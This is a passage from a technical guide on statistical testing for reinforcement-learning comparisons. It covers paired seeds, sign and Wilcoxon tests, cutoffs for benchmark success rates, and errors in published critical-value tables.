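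The ρ in the formula is the correlation between paired scores in the researchers' own runs, which can be far from the true correlation. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the scores are roughly normal, the correlation observed in ten pairs will fall between about −0.2 and 0.86 in 95% of experiments. Even a precisely measured correlation from another study therefore only suggests a range of values to try.

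Sensitivity analysis makes sense only if the runs could have been paired. For numbers from two separate papers, it is natural to assume independence and use Welch's test. If the runs shared seeds, Welch's test is usually conservative. With equal SDs and many runs, a true correlation of 0.5 lowers its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.6%, but it also misses real differences that a paired test would detect. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the false-positive rate to about 11%.

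### Correlations in an economic simulator

Udit Sharma measured seed correlations in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (December 2025). The experiments used TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government agent learns tax policy while 100 households learn how much to work and save. Sharma trained the government with and without universal basic income as an extra policy instrument, using the same 22 seeds for both.

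Sharma repeated the comparison with three goals for the government: raising GDP, reducing inequality, or both. The correlation between the two versions was 0.92 to 0.99 for final GDP and 0.68 to 0.96 for the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality. The table gives the estimated effects of basic income when the government pursued both goals.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired 95% interval | Independent 95% interval |
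|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| GDP per person (100,000s) | −0.942 | −3.142 to 1.257 | −23.051 to 21.165 |
| Ratio of tax to GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Both columns of intervals come from the same 44 runs and differ only in whether the calculation uses the pairing. A reader with only the means and SDs would get the independent intervals, all four of which include zero. With pairing, the reduction in wealth inequality is clear, and the reduction in income inequality is borderline.

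Readers can also use the interval widths to check the published correlations. For GDP, the paired interval is about a tenth as wide as the independent one, so the variance is about a hundredth as large. With similar SDs, the ratio of the variances is 1 − ρ, which implies a correlation of about 0.99, close to the 0.993 that Sharma reports.

Dividing the number of runs by 1 − ρ gives the number of independent runs that would be equally precise. When the government pursued both goals, the correlation for wealth inequality was 0.963, so the 44 runs were as precise as about 1,190 independent runs. When it pursued only GDP, that correlation was 0.681, and the 44 runs were as precise as about 138. The correlation for GDP in those same runs was 0.917, so the correlation for one outcome can't be assumed for another. The 0.681 is also uncertain, because with 22 seeds its usual 95% interval runs from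 about 0.36 to 0.86.

Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few broad tax regimes the government settles into, and that adding basic income only adjusts policy within that regime. The GDP results support this, since the two versions trained from one seed typically differed in average GDP by less than 15% of the variation across seeds. The typical difference in wealth inequality was larger, at 50 to 70% of the variation across seeds.

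This is close to the best case for pairing. The two versions used the same learning algorithm and settings, and their environments differed only by one extra action for the government. Two unrelated RL algorithms have much less in common, so correlations above 0.9 are a poor default assumption for a typical results table.

### Correlations between different agents

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that differ more. Its tasks contain a hidden condition that permanently changes how the environment behaves. In one task, a simulated patient starts to recover once the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order. The paper's method, TCIRL, learns a small state machine that tracks progress towards the condition. The paper compares TCIRL with an agent that has the correct state machine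 from the start, using the same 50 seeds for both.

In the patient task, TCIRL's mean return was 83.6 (95% interval 83.5 to 83.8), and the fully informed agent's was 83.7 (83.6 to 83.9). The paired difference was −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1).

If the runs were independent, the interval for the difference would extend about √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.21, on either side. The paired interval extends 0.2, so pairing seems to have narrowed it very little. Because the paper rounds the intervals to one decimal place, the correlation could be as high as about 0.7, but not 0.9. The paper's second task, controlling traffic lights, gives about the same upper limit. Yet the two agents use the same learning rule, and once TCIRL has found the right state machine, they face essentially the same problem.

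A long run of wins is not evidence of a high seed correlation either. In Reveron-Fonseca's audit, agents with memory won on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other. If the scores were independent and normal, with the same means and SDs, these agents would still win about 98% of pairs, or 29.5 out of 30.

### When a shared seed gains nothing

Two runs can start from the same seed and still have almost no random events in common. Patterson and colleagues give an example in Puddle World, a simple navigation task. A researcher compares a neural network with a version that has an extra output for predicting the next state. In each run, the program sets the same global seed, creates the network, and then draws the agent's starting position. The larger network needs more random numbers for its initial weights, so the random number generator is in a different state when the program draws the position.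 The two agents start in different places and receive very different data, although both runs are labeled "seed 0".

Their solution is to give the agent and the environment separate random-number generators, so the two agents being compared face the same random events in the environment even if their networks have different shapes. The TCIRL study shows how easily this match can be lost. All its agents start from the same bank of 50 seeds, and the three that store their values in tables derive the environment's randomness in the same way. The two neural-network agents first split off a separate stream of random numbers for their initial weights, so a table-based agent and a neural-network agent with the same seed may share much less randomness than two table-based agents do.

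Two runs with identical random number generators can still diverge, because once the agents choose different actions, they see different states and learn from different data. The environment may keep drawing the same random numbers, but a draw that slows one agent may not affect an agent in a different state. The shared seed then matters mainly early in training and may have little influence on the final score.

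*Probe with Participation Trophies* avoided this drift by fixing the training data. It compared two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the switch to a more selective mix of data. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, rather than each learning from its own answers. Both also started with identical values in the small set of added weights that training adjusts. The experiment was repeated 16 times for each set of answers. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one 0.6. This method matches runs much more closely than a shared seed does in ordinary RL, but it suits only questions about learning from fixed data.

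Runs with the same seed can also diverge because of hardware. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (June 2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues replayed trained robot policies with the same seed, starting state and code on different machines. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, they changed the processor but kept the same model of graphics card. The simulator's internal state diverged on all ten tasks, and on five of them the difference reached the camera images and the robot's actions. In one task, a tiny numerical difference at the first step became visible in the images at step 54, altered an action at step 58 and changed the outcome at step 88.

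Repeats on the same machine were identical in every recorded value. On another benchmark, CALVIN, changing the processor made no difference in 50 test sequences, but changing the graphics card altered the actions from the first step. These policies were already trained. During training, a changed action would also change what the agent learns, so small differences could grow more.

These problems only push the correlation towards zero. A paired test remains valid as long as the seed numbers determine the pairs, but a researcher who matches runs after seeing their scores can produce almost any p-value.

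### The price of pairing with few seeds

When the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't change the variance of the estimated gap, but it halves the degrees of freedom a t-test has for estimating that variance. Sharma's statement that pairing loses no efficiency in this case is therefore true only of the variance itself. In the DDPG example, a correlation of zero gives a paired p-value of 0.019, compared with 0.011 from Welch's test.

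For two algorithms with equal SDs, the table shows how high the correlation must be before a paired 95% interval is typically narrower than an unpaired one.

| Seeds per algorithm | t-multiplier, independent | t-multiplier, paired | Correlation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 0.06 |

With three seeds, pairing is a gamble unless the algorithms are close relatives. With 20, there is little to lose.

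Pairing can greatly reduce the number of runs needed when the correlation is real. Detecting a true gap of one SD with 80% power takes 17 runs per algorithm in an independent design, but only ten in a paired design with a correlation of 0.5. Pairing can also help in plots. When Patterson and colleagues compared the algorithms DQN and EQRC on Mountain Car, the two learning curves looked nearly indistinguishable early in training. A plot of the paired difference with its own confidence band showed the comparison more clearly, using the same runs.

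### Counting wins and flipping signs

The paired t-test assumes that the differences are roughly normal. Two other tests avoid that assumption, but both require at least the winning algorithm on each seed, so a reader cannot run either from a table of means and SDs.

The sign test uses only the winner on each seed. If neither algorithm has an advantage, each seed is like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With seven seeds, winning all of them gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016, while six wins and one loss gives 0.125.

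The sign-flip test also uses the sizes of the differences. Under its null hypothesis, a difference of +8 on some seed was just as likely to be −8. The test tries every combination of plus and minus signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. Suppose the differences on seven seeds are 8, 7, 9, 6, 10, 5 and −1, for a total of 44. Of the 128 combinations, only four give a total of at least 44 in either direction: all plus, all minus, and the two in which only the 1 has the opposite sign. The p-value is therefore 4/128, or 0.031. The sign test gives 0.125 because it ignores how small the single loss was. A paired t-test gives about 0.004.

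Neither test can give a p-value below a minimum set by the number of seeds.

| Seeds | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most losses the sign test allows at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | never significant |
| 5 | 0.0625 | never significant |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 5 |

In the invented five-seed example, where A won on every seed, the paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0009, while both sign-based tests give 0.0625. The t-test's p-value is smaller only because the test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five differences are too few to check that assumption.

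The smallest possible p-value matters even more when researchers run many tests and correct for multiple comparisons. *CÆNL* (2026), a study of neural-network classifiers, used sign-flip tests with six shared seeds, which can't produce a p-value below 0.031. The paper notes that no result could therefore remain significant after its correction for multiple tests. In a set of comparisons with ten seeds, the minimum was 0.002 and significant results were possible.

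*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses the sign-flip test with seven shared seeds. Its method, AMSC, helps an agent that learns a long series of tasks decide which of its earlier policies to reuse. One benchmark is a series of 28 decision-tree tasks, scored mainly by the average height of the learning curve on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 14 comparisons on that score, 11 had a p-value of 0.016, the lowest possible with seven seeds. AMSC's average gain was about 0.13 over the rival method MOSAIC and 0.72 over learning each task from scratch, but the two comparisons have the same p-value. The confidence intervals, 0.08 to 0.17 and 0.69 to 0.75, are far more informative here because they show how large each gain is.

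Those intervals come from resampling the seven differences, and they can be too narrow. For forgetting, another measure in the study, the interval for one comparison ran from −0.18 to −0.02, which excludes zero, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.125. The test would give that p-value if only four of the seven seeds showed any difference, all in the same direction. Seeds with a difference of zero don't affect the p-value, so the effective number of seeds can be smaller than the number trained.

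A sign test on the TCIRL study would not have this difficulty. In the traffic task, each of TCIRL's 50 runs scored higher than every run of a neural-network agent that uses the last four observations. TCIRL would therefore win all 50 pairs however the runs were paired, giving a p-value of about 2 in 10¹⁵. Corazza and colleagues instead report paired differences with confidence intervals, which also show the size of the advantage.

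The sign-flip test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no real effect, and occasional failures violate this assumption. The previous section's algorithm A usually beats the steady algorithm D but collapses in 20% of runs, which leaves both with the same true mean. With seven seeds, there is a 21% chance that A never collapses. A then wins all seven comparisons, and the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.016. As a test of means, it therefore has a false-positive rate of about 21%. The sign test gives the same p-value, but it tests whether one algorithm wins more often than the other, so the rejection is correct because A beats D in 80% of runs.

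Both tests also require independent pairs. *Endpoint Replay* pooled 12 Atari games with ten seeds each into one sign test, dropped the ties, and tested in one direction only. Suppose one agent wins on every seed in seven of the games and loses on every seed in the other five. That makes 70 wins out of 120, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. Counting each game once gives seven wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.39. The pooled test is misleading as evidence about other games because the ten seeds on one game mostly produce the same winner. Tests that pair results by task avoid this problem by using one score per game.

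### What two success rates can settle

When each test episode ends in success or failure, a reader can calculate exactly how much the missing pairing matters. Jiang, Tan and colleagues did this for robot benchmarks, which often publish only an overall success rate. They paired test episodes by starting conditions rather than training runs by seed, but the missing information is the same kind.

Suppose an old policy and a new one are each run for 50 episodes on each of ten tasks, and the old policy succeeds in 485 of the 500 episodes and the new one in 490. Episodes in which both policies succeed or both fail don't affect the new policy's net gain of five successes, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many episodes had different outcomes. The published totals are consistent with any odd number of such episodes from five to 25.

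| Both succeed | Only new succeeds | Only old succeeds | Both fail | One-sided p-value, large-sample test | One-sided p-value, exact sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 485 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| 480 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 475 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Every row has 485 successes for the old policy and 490 for the new one. (The large-sample p-values assume that the five extra successes fall in five different tasks.)

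The large-sample test is the one that Jiang and colleagues use. Let L be the net gain and S the number of episodes per task. For each task, take the number of episodes with different outcomes and subtract the square of that task's net gain divided by S. Adding these up over the tasks gives Q, and the test statistic is

Z = L / √(Q × S/(S − 1)).

The result is significant at the one-sided 0.05 level if Z exceeds 1.645. Since the published totals fix L, the smallest and largest possible values of Q determine what a reader can conclude.

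Q is smallest when the new policy never fails where the old one succeeded and all its extra successes fall in one task. In that case, Q = L − L²/50 for gains of up to 50. A gain of two gives a Z of 1.43 and a gain of three gives 1.77, so a result needs at least three extra successes to be significant.

Q is largest when the two policies never fail on the same episode. With 15 failures for the old policy and ten for the new one, their outcomes then differ on 25 episodes. If the net gain is spread evenly over five tasks, Q is 25 − 5/50, or 24.9. To guarantee significance, L would have to exceed 1.645 × √(24.9 × 50/49), or about 8.3. The actual gain of five lies between 3 and 8.3, so we can't tell from the published totals whether it is significant.

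The upper cutoff falls slightly as the new policy improves, because fewer failures limit how often the two policies can disagree. If the old policy has 485 successes (97.0%), a gain of eight, to 493 (98.6%), is enough to guarantee significance.

The lower cutoff of three is too small because it relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when only a few episodes have different outcomes. With three wins and no losses, the exact sign test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.125. Reaching significance takes at least five wins, even with no losses, so the smallest gain that could pass is five.

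### Applying the cutoffs to published claims

Jiang and colleagues applied their cutoffs to papers that claimed to beat the previous best score on a benchmark, using the previous score that each paper reported.

| Benchmark | Claims that must be significant |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

Many gains fall between the two cutoffs, and some of those would be significant if per-episode outcomes were available, so this does not mean that 80% of the LIBERO claims were wrong. The shares for RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are higher partly because few papers report results on them, which leaves the scores further apart, and large gains are easier to prove.

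LIBERO also leaves very little room for improvement. Among policies not fine-tuned with RL, the best published score on one of its sets of tasks was 99.8%, or 499 successes out of 500. A new policy can add only one success, and even the generous cutoff requires three, so no later policy can score significantly higher on that set.

The test treats the ten tasks as fixed and compares two trained policies, so a claim that passes the upper cutoff has evidence only that one policy is better than the other on those tasks. The test doesn't establish whether the method that produced the better policy would win again after retraining.

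Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks with a fixed test set require the outcome of every episode along with the overall score. For a policy that starts from 485 successes, a reader could then use the exact test to confirm a gain as small as five successes, rather than the eight needed without those outcomes.

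## Win-loss and signed-rank tests across tasks

The sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can compare two algorithms across tasks using only each algorithm's mean on each task, which most results tables include. The usual advice on how to run these tests comes from research on algorithms outside reinforcement learning.

### One score per algorithm and task

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) is about classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories. Researchers typically tested two classifiers on a dozen or so data sets to find out which was better overall. *A practical tutorial on the use of nonparametric statistical tests* (Derrac, García and colleagues, 2011) gave the same advice for evolutionary and swarm algorithms, which search partly at random for the minimum of a function. Each data set or function corresponds to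 a task in RL.

To compare two algorithms, both papers use one score per algorithm on each task, such as the mean over all runs. The test uses only the difference between the two scores on each task, not the ± column. Its sample size is the number of tasks, so two algorithms trained on 20 games give 20 observations, whether each is trained five times per game or 50.

Win-loss and signed-rank tests leave out the spread between runs, which suits the claim that one algorithm is generally better. That claim has to hold from task to task, so the relevant variation is between tasks. Any seed noise left in the means is already part of the differences between the algorithms on each task.

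Demšar's one condition is that each score be a reliable estimate of how the algorithm performs on that task. This takes "enough experiments" on each data set, preferably with the same random samples for every algorithm. Demšar doesn't say how many are enough, but the published SDs help a reader judge. Suppose one algorithm is truly better by half an SD on each of 20 tasks. With three runs per algorithm, it will have the higher mean on only 14 or 15 tasks on average, and a two-sided sign test requires 15 for significance. With 20 runs, the average rises to about 19.

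Unreliable scores can also cause false positives. Algorithm A scores about 910 but collapses to 360 in a fifth of its runs, while algorithm D always scores about 800, so their true means are equal. If they behaved this way on 20 tasks and a paper reported one run per task, A would win about 16 tasks, and a win-loss test would give a p-value of 0.012. If the paper reported the mean of five runs per task, A's chance of winning each task would fall from 80% to 53%.

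More runs cannot correct a bias that affects every task. If the agents in one paper were trained for longer than those in another, the first paper's algorithm may score slightly higher on all 20 tasks for that reason alone, and the difference will be highly significant in a test across tasks.

### Both tests on 14 data sets

Demšar's worked example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. One version fixes the minimum number of examples in a leaf, and the other tunes it. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table lists the data sets by the size of the difference in AUC between the two versions.

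| Data set | Fixed | Tuned | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| Iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 | 7 |
| Voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 | 8 |
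| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 | 9 |
| Wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 | 10 |
| Primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 | 11 |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 | 12 |
| Rheumatism | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 | 13 |
| Lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 | 14 |

The sign test counts wins. The tuned version wins ten times, loses twice and ties twice. Demšar splits the ties evenly, which makes 11 wins out of 14.

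The Wilcoxon test also uses the order of the differences:

1. Rank the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks.
2. Add up the ranks of the tasks that the first algorithm won, and separately those that the second won. Split the ranks of zero differences evenly between the two sums.
3. Compare the smaller sum, T, with a critical value. A T at or below that value is significant.

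The tuned version's ranks add up to 93 and the fixed version's to 12. As a check, the two sums must total n(n + 1)/2, which is 105 for 14 tasks. The smaller sum, T = 12, is below 21, the critical value for 14 tasks and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, so the difference is significant. The exact p-value is about 0.009.

The signed-rank test works like the sign-flip test in the previous section, but uses ranks instead of the differences themselves. If neither version has an advantage, each rank is equally likely to land in either sum. Of the 16,384 ways to assign 14 ranks to the two sums, only 70 give a particular version a sum of 12 or less.

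With more than about 25 tasks, a normal approximation is accurate enough:

z = (T − n(n + 1)/4) / √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24)

A z below −1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. The normal approximation is close even with 14 tasks, where it gives a z of −2.54 and a p-value of 0.011.

The sign test's null hypothesis is that each algorithm is equally likely to win a task. The Wilcoxon test has the slightly different null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric around zero, so it can reject when wins are evenly split but one algorithm wins by much more than it loses.

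### The mislabelled sign-test table

Demšar calls the 11 wins out of 14 significant at the 0.05 level, using a table of critical values labelled "two-tailed". But the probability of at least 11 heads in 14 fair tosses is 470/16,384, or 0.029, so the exact two-sided binomial p-value is 0.057, above the 0.05 threshold.

The 0.05 row of the table contains one-tailed values for every number of tasks from 5 to 25 except 23 and 24. Derrac and colleagues print the same table with the same label. Because wins come in whole numbers, the one-tailed and two-tailed values often coincide. Of the 21 entries, 11 are correct as labelled and the other ten are too low.

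| Tasks | Wins required by the printed table | Exact two-sided p-value | Wins actually required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.063 | impossible |
| 8 | 7 | 0.070 | 8 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.065 | 10 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.092 | 11 |
| 14 | 11 | 0.057 | 12 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.077 | 13 |
| 18 | 13 | 0.096 | 14 |
| 19 | 14 | 0.064 | 15 |
| 21 | 15 | 0.078 | 16 |
| 22 | 16 | 0.052 | 17 |

The table's entry for five tasks matters in RL because many papers test on only a handful of simulated robots. A researcher who wins on all five tasks and consults the table would report a significant result, but no two-sided sign test on five tasks can be significant at that level.

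Both papers also give a shortcut for larger samples, under which a result is significant if the number of wins reaches n/2 + 1.96 × √n/2. For 14 tasks this threshold is 10.7, so 11 wins also count as significant. The shortcut omits the usual correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve.

A reader can defend the one-tailed values if they chose the direction before seeing the results, for example because they reasonably expected tuning to help. But the Wilcoxon critical value of 21 is two-tailed, so Demšar's example uses a one-tailed threshold for the win-loss test and a two-tailed threshold for the Wilcoxon test. Computing the p-value is easier than using the table. In SciPy, `binomtest(11, 14).pvalue` returns 0.057.

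### Ties and rounding

The tuned C4.5 version's sign-test result also depends on how the analyst treats the two ties. Demšar argues, as do Derrac and colleagues, that ties support the null hypothesis and should be split evenly, with one left out if their number is odd. This gives 11 wins out of 14, which is not significant. Many statisticians drop ties instead, which leaves 10 wins out of 12 and a significant two-sided p-value of 0.039.

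Dropping ties gives an exact test of which algorithm wins more often when there is a winner. Splitting them is more cautious, because each pair of ties adds one win and one loss that never happened. Either choice is acceptable, but an analyst should make it before looking at the p-value. The Wilcoxon test is less sensitive to the choice in this example. Without the two ties, the smaller rank sum is 6.5 out of 78 and the p-value is about 0.007.

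Some ties are real, as when two agents both reach the maximum score, but others come from rounding. Both papers warn against rounding differences to one or two decimals before a Wilcoxon test, because the extra ties reduce its power. Someone working from a published table can't undo the rounding, but can break each tie both ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

An ablation in *RLDISCOVER* shows how one tie in rounded means can change a Wilcoxon p-value. The ablation removes one part at a time from the study's method of searching for new RL algorithms. One comparison covers eight task–algorithm pairs and has a published p-value of 0.383. In the published means, one pair is tied at 0.201. Breaking the tie in favour of the full method reproduces the published p-value, breaking it the other way gives 0.461, and dropping it gives 0.375. None of these p-values is close to significant.

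A win-loss count can also include wins that have no meaning. Derrac and colleagues stopped each run when its error fell below 10⁻⁸. On five of their functions, the algorithms SaDE and DE-Exp both averaged errors below that limit, such as 8.416 × 10⁻⁹ and 8.260 × 10⁻⁹. The published count of 16 wins for DE-Exp and nine for SaDE includes these five functions. Without them, the count is 12 to eight, and the two-sided p-value rises from 0.23 to 0.50.

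### SaDE against eight rivals

Derrac and colleagues use SaDE, an algorithm that adapts its own search settings as it runs, as the main example in their tutorial. They ran SaDE and eight other algorithms 50 times on each of 25 mathematical functions and published the average errors. The table shows their win counts, rank sums and Wilcoxon p-values, along with exact two-sided p-values for the sign test.

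| SaDE against | Wins–losses | Sign test | Rank sums | Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHC | 20–5 | 0.004 | 287, 38 | 0.0004 |
| PSO | 20–5 | 0.004 | 261, 64 | 0.007 |
| SSGA | 18–7 | 0.043 | 260, 65 | 0.007 |
| SS-Arit | 17–8 | 0.108 | 243, 82 | 0.030 |
| SS-BLX | 16–9 | 0.23 | 232, 93 | 0.063 |
| IPOP-CMA-ES | 15–10 | 0.42 | 239, 86 | 0.039 |
| DE-Bin | 13–12 | 1.00 | 176, 149 | above 0.2 |
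| DE-Exp | 9–16 | 0.23 | 119, 206 | above 0.2 |

Derrac and colleagues report SaDE's 17 wins against SS-Arit as significant at the 0.1 level. The 0.1 row of the sign-test table is one-tailed throughout, and the correct two-sided p-value just misses. Their 0.05 verdicts stand, because the table's entry for 25 tasks, 18 wins, happens to be right. (These p-values treat each comparison as if it were the only one. The next section deals with the problem of making eight.)

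The win-loss and signed-rank tests give very different results when SaDE is compared with IPOP-CMA-ES. SaDE won on only 15 of 25 functions, which could easily happen by chance, but its wins were mostly larger than its losses.

Since the tests use only the means, a reader can recompute the results from the published table of errors. The table probably misprints SaDE's error on function 13 as 70.7. With that value, SaDE would beat IPOP-CMA-ES on 14 functions and PSO on 19, but the reported counts are 15 and 20. Changing the value to 0.707 exactly reproduces both counts and the smaller rank sums of 86 and 64.

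### The scale of the scores still matters

The same calculation shows that Derrac and colleagues ranked the raw errors, although they advise rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 when tasks have different ranges. The errors range from less than 10⁻⁸ on some functions to more than a million on another. On function 3, IPOP-CMA-ES found the exact minimum and SaDE had an average error of 6,560. SaDE's loss on this function gets the highest rank largely because errors there are large.

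An alternative to ranking the raw differences is to first divide each one by the average of the two scores, which Demšar mentions for the t-test. SaDE and IPOP-CMA-ES both reached the stopping error on three functions. On the other 22, ranking the raw differences gives a p-value of about 0.03, and ranking the relative differences gives about 0.14.

The analyst therefore still has to choose a scale when using a Wilcoxon test. The test replaces the size of each difference with its rank, which makes sense only if a larger difference on one task counts for more than a smaller one on another. Raw Atari scores badly violate this condition, since a good score is about 20 in Pong and many thousands in other games.

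Rescaling helps only if the reference points are sensible. *RLDISCOVER* converts returns to a "fitness" score using bounds set for each task. On MountainCar, an agent that never reaches the goal gets a fitness of 0.908, so if 1 is the top of the scale, no improvement on that agent can exceed 0.092. One of the study's differences on LunarLander is 0.287, so MountainCar will probably get a low rank in the signed-rank test however much an algorithm improves there. The sign test avoids this problem because rescaling a task's scores doesn't change which algorithm won.

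### The case against a paired t-test across tasks

The obvious alternative is a paired t-test on the task differences. In the C4.5 example, the mean difference is 0.0155 and its standard error is 0.0054, so t is 2.85 and the p-value is 0.014. Demšar raises three objections to this test.

The average difference across tasks equals the difference between the two algorithms' average scores, so a t-test makes sense only if averaging scores across tasks does. An average over medical data sets for the same disease may be meaningful, but an average of raw scores over unrelated games mostly reflects the games with the largest scores.

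The test also assumes that the differences are normally distributed unless there are about 30 tasks or more, and benchmarks usually have fewer. With so few tasks, as with small sets of runs, a normality test would miss most departures from normality.

Finally, outliers inflate the standard error. Suppose the C4.5 scores had no upper limit and the largest gain, on lymphography, had been 0.63 instead of 0.063. The average gain would more than triple, but the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.014 to 0.23, making the evidence for the tuned version look weaker. The Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.009 because the gain on lymphography already had the highest rank.

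Using ranks loses little power even when the t-test's assumptions hold. With many tasks and normal differences, a Wilcoxon test on 100 tasks has about as much power as a t-test on 95, while a sign test on 100 tasks has only about as much as a t-test on 64.

Demšar also compared the tests on real data, using 40 data sets and several standard classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, Demšar drew ten data sets at random, ran the tests, and repeated this 1,000 times. In some rounds, data sets that favoured one classifier were more likely to be drawn, to imitate a researcher whose chosen problems suit a particular method.

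The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test in almost all cases. A t-test on relative differences was slightly weaker than the ordinary t-test. The sign test was much weaker than the others, and Demšar called it "too weak to be generally useful". He concluded that real differences between classifiers are far enough from normal to weaken the t-test, and recommended the Wilcoxon test unless there are many data sets or good reason to expect normality.

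These results are weaker evidence for the Wilcoxon test than they seem. Demšar could measure how often each test rejected the null hypothesis, but not how often it was right to reject it, because nobody knew which classifier was truly better across such data sets. Demšar acknowledges this and argues that the right answer partly depends on which kind of difference a researcher cares about. The sign test's weakness also comes partly from the sample size. With ten tasks, it needs nine wins to reject the null hypothesis, so its true false-positive rate is 2.1% instead of 5%, compared with 4.9% for the Wilcoxon test.

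### Nine wins out of nine

*RLDISCOVER* started its search from strong public versions of the SAC algorithm and produced a new program for each of nine simulated-robot tasks. It reports means and SDs from three seeds. Six of the nine gains are smaller than the combined SD of the two versions, and on Walker2d the return rose only from 4,672 to 4,690. Tests on single tasks would give little evidence of improvement. But the new programs have higher means on all nine tasks, so the sign test and the Wilcoxon test both give a p-value of 0.004.

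The credibility of that p-value depends on how the programs were chosen. The search trains five finalists on each task and keeps the best. If all five were only as good as the original, the best of them would still beat it five times out of six by luck, and nine wins out of nine would happen 19% of the time. The researchers recognized this bias and retrained the chosen programs for at least eight of the nine tasks. But they reused the same three seeds, so some of the luck may have carried over.

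The tasks are not fully independent either. Two of them use the same simulated walker, one for walking and one for running, so a change that helps with one probably helps with the other. The nine tasks therefore provide less evidence than nine unrelated tasks would.

The study's ablation has the opposite problem, too few tasks to detect much. With eight pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008, and significance at the 0.05 level requires the smaller of the two rank sums, T, to be 3 or less. In one comparison, the full method beat a version without the first stage of the search on six pairs and lost on two. The losses had ranks 4 and 5, so T was 9 and the p-value was 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that the design has little power and treat the result as only suggestive.

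### Forty tasks instead of three seeds

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) had enough tasks to avoid this problem. They showed a language model its earlier attempts at a task together with the rewards, and tested whether the rewards helped. For comparison, they replaced the rewards with random numbers or left them out. They used 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks, with three seeds per condition.

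Kwon and colleagues averaged over the seeds and paired the results by task. Pairing by seed would have left three observations, each an average over all 40 tasks. They argue that this would hide the spread between tasks and make the confidence intervals misleadingly narrow. They are right if the claim is meant to extend to other tasks of the same kind. For a claim about these 40 tasks alone, the spread between them is not a source of error, and pairing by seed would be legitimate, though the test would be very weak with only three seeds.

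Their main analysis uses paired t-tests. Demšar's objections are weaker here because there are more than 30 tasks and all the scores within a benchmark use the same scale. The researchers also drew the tasks at random from each benchmark, which few RL studies do, so the results can support a claim about the whole benchmark. All six p-values were above 0.4, and Wilcoxon tests on the same pairs agreed.

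This does not show that the rewards had no effect. On the HumanEval+ programming tasks, the estimated benefit of real rewards over none was 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.6 to 13.0. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a benefit of ten points, which would be well worth having.

### Pooling games and seeds

*Endpoint Replay* (July 2026) pools 12 Atari games with ten seeds each into one sign test of its method, which compresses an agent's store of past experience. The method beat an ordinary store of the same size in 82 of the 120 pairs when the store was a tenth of the usual size, and in 80 when it was a fiftieth. The study reports both results as significant, and the p-value for 82 wins is below 0.0001.

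This test has a valid null hypothesis, that on every one of the 12 games either method is equally likely to win a given seed. If that is true and the runs are independent, the 120 results are like 120 fair coin tosses. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the methods differ on at least one of these games. It doesn't show that the new method is better on most of them, or that it would be better on other games.

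The total of 82 leaves a wide range of possibilities.

| Wins out of ten seeds | Games won by the new method | Sign test across games |
|---|---|---|
| 7 on ten games, 6 on two | 12 of 12 | 0.0005 |
| 10 on eight games, 2 on one, 0 on three | 8 of 12 | 0.39 |
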